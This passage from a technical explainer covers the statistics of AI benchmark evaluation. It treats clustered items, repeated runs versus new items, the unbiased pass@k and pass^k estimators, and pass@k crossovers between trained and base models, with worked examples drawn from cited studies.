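The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is the design effect. If 100 queries come in 20 groups of five with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the set is about as informative as 100/1.8 = 56 independent queries. The minimum detectable difference rises from 14 points to 18.

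For a comparison, r is the correlation between the differences D. It is usually lower than the correlation between the scores because some of the shared difficulty cancels out. If r were 0.2 for A and B, the standard error of A's lead would rise from 5.0 to 6.7 points, and the p-value of the Wald test would rise from 0.046 to 0.14.

A clustered standard error makes this correction without assuming a single value of r. For each group, add up how far each item's D is from the overall average. Then square these group totals and add them together:

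clustered standard error = √(sum of squared group totals)/n

The group total is large if the deviations within a group have the same sign and small if they cancel out. Miller computed clustered errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error of a model's score was three times as large as the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which contains each mathematics problem in several languages, and 1.1 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's method from two models to many.

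Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of grouping directly. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems that contains many variants of each template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from it, spread over different numbers of templates, and recorded how much one small model's score varied:

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
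|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The 2.7 is lower than the usual formula gives, partly because each problem's score was averaged over 16 attempts. The ordinary intervals stayed about equally wide throughout, so the problem couldn't be detected from their width. With only ten templates, a ten-point difference between two models could easily be noise. More variants would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.74 between variants, going from five to ten per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

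Tasks from the same real source are often less alike than tasks from the same template. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software repositories, and the typical correlation within a repository was about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

A clustered analysis is unreliable when a set has very few groups, because it has to estimate the variation between groups from those few. When Qiu resampled whole groups, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories, and never with one repository. Earlier results can provide a estimate of this variation instead. Widening the ordinary interval by the square root of a design effect estimated from other data brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for single attempts. For success within 16 attempts, the same correction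 brought coverage to only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. A Success@k interval on a heavily grouped set may therefore still be too narrow after this correction.

What counts as a group is not always obvious. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as groups, the number of unresolved neighbors rose from four of nine to six. In one case, the leading model's 6.6-point advantage was concentrated in a few subjects, and the number of questions required jumped from 432 to 13,621. This correction makes sense if the 14 subjects stand for a wider range, but if they are exactly the subjects of interest, the original count of four is better. Qiu demonstrates the distinction on the mathematics set MATH-500. The score varied a lot when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, as a grouping formula predicted, but keeping the mix constant removed this extra variation.

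### A query set unlike real use

Adding items doesn't correct a test set whose mix of queries differs from real use. Suppose that system A succeeds on 80% of product lookups and 40% of troubleshooting questions. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it scores 60%. If four out of five real users ask troubleshooting questions, its success rate in use is 48%. A test set of 10,000 queries with the same equal mix would give an interval of 59% to 61%, which is narrow but excludes the 48% that users would see.

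Klearman, Revutchi and Garg (2026), in *Coverage Not Averages*, describe this happening at the AI company Scale. They tuned a search system until it did very well on questions they had written in close collaboration with a customer. When people tried the system, their queries were unlike the test questions.

The team then sorted the documents in NFCorpus, a public benchmark about nutrition and health, into 326 clusters by subject. About 30% of the test queries concerned tumor biology, while many large clusters had few queries or none. The researchers wrote new queries for some of the neglected clusters. The best of three search methods scored 0.87 on cancer cell lines but only 0.48 on statistical methods, so the original queries had missed at least one subject on which search performed poorly.

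Klearman and colleagues recommend reporting a score for each cluster, but with small sets this makes each score much less certain. A hundred queries spread evenly over ten clusters leave ten for each, and a score of 50% on ten queries has a half-width of 26 points. If a team knows the real share of each kind of query, it can instead weight the scores by those shares, which would correct the 60% above to 48%.

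### When a small set is enough

Small sets are enough to detect large effects. If A's true lead were 20 points, with 26% of queries discordant, about 45 queries would give 80% power to detect it. The theorem search engine's 18-point lead over Gemini was clear with 111 queries. A small set can also catch a change that breaks a system. Tateno lists this among the uses of the 50-query retrieval sets, but says they do not replace a full evaluation.

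Expert items may also be so expensive that the only alternative to a small set is no set. A hundred carefully checked problems can then be more useful than a thousand careless ones, provided nobody uses them to rank systems three points apart. Some early retrieval research is also encouraging. *A few good topics* recounts that in 1998 Zobel found that results on one set of 25 topics predicted reasonably well how systems compared on another 25.

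Developers can also select items deliberately. tinyBenchmarks, a 2024 method by Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues, evaluates language models on small parts of larger benchmarks. As Kotawala points out, it aims to estimate scores accurately and cheaply, which is different from having enough items to test whether two models differ. At best, a chosen subset reproduces the full benchmark's score, including its item noise. Even if a few dozen tasks predicted a model's SWE-bench Verified score perfectly, that score's interval would still have the four-point half-width that comes with 500 tasks. The subset's own interval also needs a method that accounts for the selection, because the usual formulas assume a random draw.

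In *Fewer topics?* (2019), Roitero and colleagues found such subsets in three TREC retrieval collections: small sets of topics that ranked systems as accurately as all the topics did. Significance tests on these subsets missed some of the significant differences, though fewer than tests on random subsets of the same size. Other subsets ranked the systems badly. Identifying the good subsets requires results on the full set, and a subset that ranks old systems correctly may misrank a new system that fails on different queries.

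## What do repeated runs and seeds add?

Repeating a run reduces run noise but not item noise. Repeated runs on 100 items therefore make one system's score only moderately more precise. They help more when comparing two systems that tend to fail on the same items, because much of the item noise then cancels out. Repeating runs does not help if a system returns identical results every time.

### Item variance and run variance

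Each item has its own success probability, the share of runs in which the system would succeed on it. Call this pᵢ for item i, and call the average over all items p. The variance of a single result, p(1 − p), is the sum of two parts:

item variance = average of (pᵢ − p)²

run variance = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The item variance is large when some items are much harder than others. The run variance is large when many items could go either way. Averaging K runs divides only the run variance by K, while adding items reduces both kinds of noise. For N items with K runs each,

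standard error = √((item variance + run variance/K)/N)

Suppose a system succeeds 80% of the time on half of all items and 20% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, and each item's rate differs from that by 0.3, so the item variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The run variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for every item. With 100 items, the standard error is 5.0 points for one run and 3.5 points for five, and more runs cannot reduce it below √(0.09/100), or 3.0 points.

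| Runs of the same 100 items | Standard error for items of this kind | Standard error for these 100 items only | Result of treating every answer as a new item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Counting an item as solved if any of several runs solves it raises the score, unlike averaging the runs. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks and found that, on a measure that gives partial credit, the best of three attempts scored roughly eight points above a single attempt.

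### Why five runs of 100 items are not 500 items

Five runs of 100 items produce 500 results, and the usual formula with n = 500 gives a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 3.5. Miller warns against this calculation because several answers to the same question are not independent.

The results for one item form a group, like several queries about one document. Their correlation is the item variance divided by the total variance, 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.44, so the 500 results are equivalent to results from about 205 independent items, and the standard error is again 3.5 points. An evaluator can average each item's results and compute the standard error from the 100 averages.

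For a fixed number of answers, new items are always at least as good as more runs. Repeated runs make sense when good items are scarce or expensive. If writing an item costs 25 times as much as one more answer, a team with the variances above gets the most precision for its money with about seven runs per item (√(25 × 0.16/0.09) ≈ 6.7).

### Measuring the two parts

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) includes enough detail to separate the two kinds of noise. One coding agent was run five times on 32 test cases, which paired each of 16 programming scenarios with two simulated users. The agent passed the formal checks in all five runs on 15 cases, in no runs on one case, and in some runs but not others on the remaining 16. The average pass rate was 72.5%, and the counts for each case give a run variance of about 0.13 and an item variance of about 0.07. The standard error is therefore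 7.9 percentage points for one run, 5.5 for five and 4.7 for unlimited runs. These figures are probably too low, because the two cases in each scenario are related.

This calculation needs a correction because, with only five runs, an item with a true success probability of 50% can easily score 20% or 80%, which makes the items look more different than they are. The variance of the 32 averages is 0.097, but 0.026 of that is run noise (the run variance divided by five). Wang tested the same correction on differences between two models, using five answers per question from a mathematics test. Without the correction, the estimated item variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

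Item-level results also give a much better estimate of run noise than the overall scores do. In Wang's simulation of 100 items with five runs each, an estimate based on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual items.

Podivilov and colleagues describe their small benchmark as stable because its quality index, an average of six measures on a 0–100 scale, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points between runs. That figure leaves out item noise. The pass rate is also much less stable than the index, with about 6.3 points of run noise in a single run.

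### Run noise in coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 agent runs by testing 12 configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The configurations combine three models, two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings. The best and worst of each configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

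According to the paper's summary, the standard deviation is above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. This is true of only three of the six configurations run at that temperature, whose standard deviations range from 1.0 to 1.8 points. But none of the six was more stable than the same model and scaffold at its normal temperature.

A small difference early in a run can decide the outcome. In two runs at temperature 0, a Qwen model produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) on a task in the Django web framework. It then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. The first run ended with a patch in the wrong place, and the second solved the task.

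Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation, detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These run counts apply only to the same 500 tasks, because they leave out item noise. One configuration averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. For 500 tasks drawn at random, a single run at that score has a total standard error of 2.1 points, so item noise must also be about 1.5 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the total only to about 1.6 points.

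A few repeated runs can still expose a false lead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a test in which one configuration scored 0.054 higher than another over five tasks, entirely because of a 0.300 advantage on one task. Jarmak then ran both configurations three times. The average lead shrank to 0.0035, and both configurations scored 0.800 every time on the task that had produced the original lead.

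### Repeated runs in a comparison

For a comparison, the item variance in the formula becomes the variance of the true lead from item to item, and the run variances of the two systems add up:

standard error of the difference = √((item variance of the lead + run variance of A/K + run variance of B/K)/N)

Suppose B succeeds on 80% of attempts at the easy items and 20% at the hard ones, and A's success rate is five points higher on every item. A's lead then has zero variance across items. With 100 items, the standard error of the difference is 5.6 points with one run of each system and 1.8 points with ten. Ten runs therefore give 80% power to detect the five-point lead. A single run would need about 1,000 items for the same power, so in this example adding runs helps as much as adding items.

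In real comparisons, one model's lead over the other usually varies from question to question. Miller gives an example with 198 questions, success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' probabilities. Going from one answer per question to ten reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, and unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6.

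Wang measured how much repeated runs help in evaluating real models. The "all-pairs" method uses question-level results from many models to compute the noise in the difference between each pair. It covers more than 100,000 pairs across many benchmarks and settings, excluding pairs in which one model is clearly better. Run noise in these differences was usually larger than item noise. On the mathematics set MATH-500, the standard error from item noise was typically less than half of that from run noise.

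For HumanEval's 164 problems and models that solve about half of them, Wang gives these approximate figures:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Pairing and averaging work well together because pairing cancels shared item difficulty and averaging removes run noise. The last column gives the smallest significant difference. A true difference must be about 1.4 times that size to be detected with 80% power, or roughly three to six points in the last row.

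Wang also found that, as a rule of thumb for single runs, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one score. In the running example, the difference between A and B has a paired standard error of 5.0 points, and one score has a standard error of 4.9 points. A reader can therefore estimate the uncertainty of a lead even when a leaderboard publishes only total scores.

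Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which most items are either very easy or very hard. If two models have the same success probability on each item, half the variance of each score is item noise, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The other half is run noise, which doesn't cancel, so the variance of the difference is the sum of the two halves, or the variance of one score. The rule works less well on multiple-choice tests where models score close to chance. It also failed on SWE-bench Verified for a system that filtered another system's answers by a fixed procedure, because the two systems' results were not independent.

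Repeated runs can establish a difference between models that is too small to matter to anyone using them. If one model answers each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time and another does so 61% of the time, enough runs will prove that the second is better. But Wang points out that both would score 100% if each model answered every question many times and gave its most common answer.

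### What should the interval cover?

Some researchers report only the spread between runs on a fixed set of items. According to Wang, the paper on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench does this. Wang calls the paper's intervals incorrect because a benchmark is usually meant to measure an ability beyond its own questions.

In *SafeLLM4SE*, Ortin (2026) recommends repeating a benchmark until the confidence interval is narrow enough. In the paper's example, a Qwen coding model ran through HumanEval 67 times and solved 82.4% of the problems on average, with a 95% interval from 81.9% to 82.9%. Ortin states that this interval describes repeated runs on a fixed set of 164 problems.

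For new problems of the same kind, the interval would be much wider. The standard deviation between Ortin's runs was 2.0 points, while one run on 164 random problems has a total standard error of 3.0 points at that score. Because variances add, item noise accounts for a standard error of 2.2 points (2.0² + 2.2² ≈ 3.0²). The interval for new problems is therefore about 78% to 87%, and another thousand runs would barely change it.

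The paper's main comparison still holds after this correction. A Gemini model solved about 93% of the problems, and Ortin reports that it led by 11.0 points, with an interval from 10.3 to 11.6. Even without the benefit of pairing, adding item noise widens the interval only to roughly 6 to 16 points.

In Keller and colleagues' terms, an interval based on run noise alone gives the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, and one that includes item noise gives the uncertainty in generalized accuracy. NIST advises evaluators to state which accuracy they are measuring because the two need different methods.

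The run-only interval works for a team that reruns the same tests every night to check whether a software change has broken its agent, but not for claiming that one model is generally better at programming. People use leaderboards to choose models for their own tasks, so Wang's objection is right for most published scores.

### Training seeds, prompts and computing environment

The runs so far differ only in the random choices a system makes while answering. A sampling seed controls some of these choices, so repeating a run with new seeds measures how much they change the result. Fixing the seed can make a result reproducible, but it gives no information about the results other seeds would give.

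A training seed controls random choices made during training, such as a model's starting weights and the order of its data. It can make the model better or worse on many items at once, so adding test items or repeated answers does not average out its effect. If training seeds alone shift scores by a standard deviation of two points, and researchers train one model with each of two methods, the difference between their scores has a standard error of at least 2.8 points. Training several models with each method can reduce this error.

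Jarmak recounts a 2018 study in which Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych compared single scores from two identical systems and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of comparisons, instead of the expected 5%. In such a case, the test may be right that the two trained models differ, but that is no evidence that one training method is better. The size of the problem depends on the benchmark. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found more significant differences than expected by chance on one question-answering test, but fewer on a test of commonsense reasoning. (Reporting only the best seed adds a bias of its own.)

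Prompt wording can matter even more. Jarmak reports that a 2023 study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed the formatting of prompts without changing their meaning, and accuracy moved by a median of 7.5 points across 53 tasks and by as much as 76 points. Most were classification tasks or tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt, so agents on long tasks may be more or less sensitive. Repeating one prompt a hundred times doesn't measure this variation. If a claim should hold for other reasonable wordings, the evaluation has to include some of them.

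The computing environment can also change a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. The model scored six points higher with no limits than with strict enforcement of the recommended ones (p < 0.01). Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the change in score was within the noise. Beyond that, the agent could use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

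Repeated runs under the same limits would not have revealed this effect, because the limits affect every run equally. Two systems therefore need the same resources for a fair comparison. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because of network traffic, but did not measure the effect. It recommends running tests at several times and on several days to average out this variation.

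### Systems that gain nothing from repetition

For a deterministic search engine, every pᵢ is either 0 or 1, so the run variance is zero and the standard error is the same for one run as for a thousand. If A and B are both deterministic, running them again changes neither the 26 discordant queries nor the mid-p value of 0.052. Only new queries can provide more evidence. A second run is still useful for checking that the engine is deterministic.

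Run noise returns if a language model with any randomness in its output rewrites the queries or reranks the results. In a comparison between such a system and a deterministic engine, only the random system needs repeated runs.

Lowering a language model's temperature is not a substitute for averaging over repeated runs. In Miller's example, a model takes a true-or-false test on which its success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so probabilities above 0.5 become 1 and those below become 0. Run noise disappears, but the item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run stays the same, and averaging over runs can no longer reduce it.

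Wang found a similar pattern on the programming test CRUXEval. Run noise was larger than item noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while total noise was about the same at both temperatures. A lower temperature can also change the score. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, the average fell from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature therefore makes sense only if the system will be used at that temperature.

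## How is success within k attempts estimated from repeated samples?

To estimate pass@k, an evaluator usually makes more than k attempts at each item and calculates how often a random k of them would include a success. The standard formula for this is right on average. Putting an observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a score that is too low on average if each item's own rate is used, and usually too high if the average rate for the whole set is used. Without further assumptions, no formula gives a reliable pass@k for a k larger than the number of attempts made.

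### The unbiased estimator

Suppose a model solves an item with probability p on each independent attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the item's true pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The evaluator knows only that c of n attempts succeeded, not the value of p.

Chen and colleagues consider every possible set of k attempts among the n. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(n, k) sets in total, and C(n − c, k) of them consist only of failures. The estimate is the share of sets with at least one success:

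pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

With n = 10 attempts, c = 3 successes and k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. If fewer than k attempts failed, every set includes a success and the estimate is 1. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n.

The estimator is unbiased for every n ≥ k, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. The attempts in any particular set of k all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected fraction of sets in which every attempt fails is also (1 − p)^k.

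The simpler method puts the observed rate of 0.3 into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832. It treats the five attempts as drawn with replacement, so it can count the same failure several times. The unbiased estimator draws them without replacement, so the chance of five failures is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 1/12.

If p really were 0.3, the true pass@5 would be 0.832, and the simple formula would be exactly right for this item. But a model with p = 0.3 succeeds exactly three times in only about a quarter of tests:

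| Successes in 10 attempts | Probability if p = 0.3 | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.1% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 23.3% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | 1 | 0.990 or more |
| Average | | 0.832 | 0.760 |

The simple formula's estimate is seven points too low on average. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so a success count below its expected value lowers the estimate more than a count equally far above raises it.

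With 50 attempts instead of ten, the simple formula averages 0.818, so the same model looks better only because the evaluator sampled it more times. Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remains even when n is more than five times k. Published evaluations use different values of n. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of the coding model StarCoder used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models behind an API. At any k above 1, the simple formula would have favored the open models. With the unbiased estimator, the API models' scores are noisier but not biased downward.

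### The standard error across items

If n equals k, the estimate for an item is 0 when every attempt failed and 1 otherwise. The benchmark's score is then the proportion of items with at least one success, so the Wilson interval applies.

If n is larger than k, items can have fractional values such as 0.917. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) sets out the calculation. It applies the estimator to each item, averages the results, and takes the standard error from their spread:

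standard error = √(sum of (item's value − mean)²/(N − 1))/√N

Here N is the number of items. The spread reflects both item noise and run noise, so neither needs a separate correction. To compare two systems on the same items, an evaluator can apply the same formula to the item-by-item differences.

Consider again a system that succeeds 80% of the time on half of all items and 20% on the other half. Its pass@5 is almost 100% on the easy items and 67% on the hard ones, or 83.6% overall. With 100 items, the standard error depends on n as follows:

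| Attempts per item | Standard error of pass@5 (points) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.7 |
| unlimited | 1.6 |

Doubling the attempts from five to ten helps a lot here, but going from 20 to 100 hardly does.

Milletarì and Kundu derive the run noise in each item's estimate exactly. With q = 1 − p, its variance is the sum, for r from 1 to k, of

C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r)/C(n, k) × (q^(2k − r) − q^(2k))

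The fraction is the probability that two randomly chosen sets of k attempts share exactly r attempts. Two such sets contain 2k − r different attempts, so all of them fail with probability q^(2k − r). For the hard items above, the variance falls from 0.220 with five attempts to 0.083 with ten.

In practice, the evaluator has to substitute c/n for p, which makes the estimated run noise zero for an item with no successes.

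Milletarì and Kundu's framework has three levels: attempts within tasks, tasks within scenarios (such as retail or banking), and scenarios within the benchmark. It assumes that attempts are independent given the task, and that tasks are independent draws from a common population. The variance above includes only run noise, so claims about new tasks require adding item noise to it.

### Why pooling gives a different quantity

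Pooling means averaging the success rate over all items before applying the formula. In the example with easy and hard items, the pooled rate is 50%, which gives a pass@5 estimate of 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9%, while the true pass@5 is 83.6%.

The pooled calculation assumes that every item has a 50% success probability. On the actual benchmark, many extra attempts go to easy items that are already solved. If a system always solves half the items and never solves the rest, its pass@k is 50% for every k, but the pooled figure approaches 100% as k grows. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that true pass@k never exceeds the pooled figure, and is below it whenever success probabilities vary between items and k is above 1.

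### What counts as an attempt

The estimator needs n separate attempts at the same item. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) calls it a category error to use the number of test cases for one program as n. If a program passes seven of its ten test cases, entering n = 10, c = 7 and k = 5 gives a pass@5 of 100%, even though the only program written is wrong.

Agents can also violate independence by changing the systems they work on. If the first attempt at booking a flight leaves a reservation in the database, the second attempt is a different task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore states the formula only for attempts that leave the external state unchanged for later ones. Evaluators usually ensure this by resetting the environment between attempts.

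Estimating success within k attempts also requires a rule for technical faults. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces the business-task benchmark Thinkingbox, counts API errors and other system errors as failed attempts. Its scores therefore measure the whole setup, so an unreliable connection would lower them.

### Success in all k attempts

For one item, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is p^k. Its unbiased estimator is the share of sets that contain only successes:

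pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

With three successes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass^5 is zero, because no set of five can consist only of successes.

For a single item, this estimate can be very noisy. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Its estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, while its estimated pass@8 is 100%. *AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. One more success in the ten trials would have raised the estimate to 20%, and one fewer would have lowered it to zero. Because the estimator is right on average, these errors tend to cancel in the mean over many items.

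*One Success Isn't Reliability* avoids the zeros by using (c/n)^k, with 20 trials on each of 507 tasks. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this estimate is too high on average. For a task with a true success rate of 50%, the true pass^5 is 3.1%, but (c/20)⁵ averages 4.8%. The other estimator is correct on average partly because of its zeros, so I think it is the better choice for a benchmark's overall score.

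Pooling underestimates pass^k, although it overestimates pass@k. The system with easy and hard items succeeds five times in a row on 16.4% of items, but the pooled rate gives 0.5⁵ = 3.1%. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this error for 16 models on 99 programming problems. Raising each model's overall pass rate to the fifth power missed the share of problems solved in all five runs by about 34 percentage points on average. A two-parameter statistical model that let success rates vary between problems came within three points.

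When k equals n, pass^k is the share of items solved on every attempt, so the usual paired tests apply. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses one of these, McNemar's test, to check whether a change of settings makes agents more consistent.

### A Bayesian alternative

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) recommend replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the average success probability. When answers are scored as right or wrong, they use a uniform prior for each question's success probability, so c successes in n trials give an estimate of (c + 1)/(n + 2). The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all questions. The method also handles answers graded on more than two levels and can use results from an earlier version of a model as a prior, though in simulations too much prior data made the rankings worse.

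The method was tested on four mathematics contests, with 80 trials per question. The comparison was how many trials each measure needed before its ranking of 11 models matched a reference ranking and stayed matched. On the HMMT contest, the Bayesian score needed about 44 trials on average, and the best version of pass@k needed about 70. On BrUMO, the figures were 27 and 49.

The reference was the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 trials, which is pass@1. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian score always ranks models exactly as average accuracy does. The experiment therefore compared how quickly pass@1 and pass@k reproduce a ranking by pass@1. A model can rank higher on pass@8 because it really solves more problems within eight attempts, and this experiment would count that as an error. Noise also explains part of pass@k's slower convergence, because pass@k still took longer in a simulation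 where all the measures eventually produced the same ranking. The results support using average accuracy to rank models on single attempts, but they don't show that pass@k is wrong for users who can check several attempts.

The Bayesian interval assumes independent trials and treats the questions as fixed, so it covers only run noise. For 30 questions, half with a success rate of 80% and half with 20%, running 80 trials per question gives a Bayesian standard deviation of 0.8 points. Drawing new questions of the same kind would add item noise with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

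The same approach can estimate pass@k itself, and Hariri and colleagues' software includes a function for this. The prior matters more for pass@k. With a uniform prior, an item with no successes in ten attempts still gets an estimated pass@5 of 31%. This would inflate the score considerably on a benchmark with many items the model cannot solve.

### Forecasting beyond the attempts made

With n attempts per item, the unbiased estimator works only for k up to n. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that for larger k, Success@k generally cannot be determined from such data, no matter how many items are added.

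One attempt per item is not enough to estimate pass@2. A model that scores 50% could have a 50% chance of solving each item, which would make its pass@2 75%. It could also always solve half the items and never solve the others, which would make its pass@2 50%. Testing more items with one attempt each would not distinguish the two cases.

The counts of successes in n attempts generally determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ across items. Multiplying out (1 − p)^k produces terms up to p^k, so the counts generally can't determine pass@k when k is larger than n. The proof assumes that items are drawn at random from a population, that attempts are independent and that each item has the same number of them. There are exceptions to this limit. For example, if two attempts at the same item always had the same result across unlimited items, every item would have a success probability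 of 0 or 1, and pass@k would be known for every k.

Singh and Singh calculated how large the gap is for Llama-3 models, using public data with 10,000 attempts per problem. They worked out which values of pass@1000 would be compatible with 16 or 64 attempts on an unlimited number of such problems:

| Model and problems | pass@1000 from the full data | Possible range, n = 16 | Possible range, n = 64 |
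|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| 70B, MATH | 96.9% | 92.5% to 99.997% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| 70B, GSM8K | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 70B, CodeContests | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

These ranges contain no sampling error, so the ranges for a real benchmark would be wider. For a finite set, Singh and Singh give a simple interval based on the share of items with no success. If 20 of 100 items remain unsolved after ten attempts, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the unsolved share is 12.7% to 29.2%. After 20 attempts, the unsolved share is at most the ten-attempt share and at least its square, the value it would have if all items were equally hard. The interval for pass@20 is therefore 70.8% to 98.4%. Singh and Singh describe this method as deliberately coarse.

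A forecast can be much more precise if it assumes a particular distribution of difficulty. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fitting a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, to the items' success probabilities and using it to calculate pass@k at large k. The left end of the distribution, where success is very unlikely, affects this calculation most. For example, if the failure rate falls in proportion to 1/√k, halving it always takes four times as many attempts.

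Singh and Singh tested a beta forecast with n = 64 on the same four cases. Its pass@1000 differed by 0.2 to about 4 points from their reference values, which allow for problems that might be solved with still more attempts. On GSM8K, where the error was only 0.2 points, the forecast understated the remaining failure rate by a factor of at least 85. Such a forecast may be good enough for a benchmark score but useless for estimating rare failures. Singh and Singh want researchers to present these forecasts separately from direct estimates, rather than reject them.

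### When two systems swap places

Two systems can rank differently at different k. Suppose system X succeeds 80% of the time on 60 of 100 items and never on the other 40, while system Y succeeds 25% of the time on every item:

| k | X, pass@k | Y, pass@k | X, pass^k | Y, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 25.0% | 48.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 59.5% | 57.8% | 30.7% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 76.3% | 19.7% | 0.1% |
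| 10 | 60.0% | 94.4% | 6.4% | under 0.1% |

X has a higher pass@k than Y up to k = 3 but a lower one from k = 4, so a comparison needs to state k and use the same k for both. X has the higher pass^k at every k.

Training for a particular k can create such differences. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) trained models to maximize pass@1, pass@4 or pass@8, and each did best when evaluated at the k it was trained for, or the nearest one available. The best sampling temperature can also depend on k. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

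These crossovers are central to a debate about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. In the best-known plots, the trained model scores higher than its base model at k = 1, but the base model scores higher by k = 256. Some researchers conclude that the training only makes the model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

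*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) argues that a crossover has to be shown in the paired difference between the two models on the same problems, with confidence bands that hold for all values of k at once. By that standard, it finds published crossovers at standard token limits far more fragile than they appear in the plots. One reason is the limit on answer length. The study compared the trained model DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model at limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The limit cut off up to 30.6% of the base model's answers, and raising it reduced that share. Two models compared at the same k and token limit may therefore not have an equal chance to finish their answers.

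*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) takes the opposite view and argues from a theoretical model that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k at some k. Its evidence from real models is weaker. It uses values read from published curves, and on the mathematics set MATH500 neither trained model falls behind its base model at any k up to 256. The paper suggests that the loss occurs at a larger k, but the curves can't confirm that.

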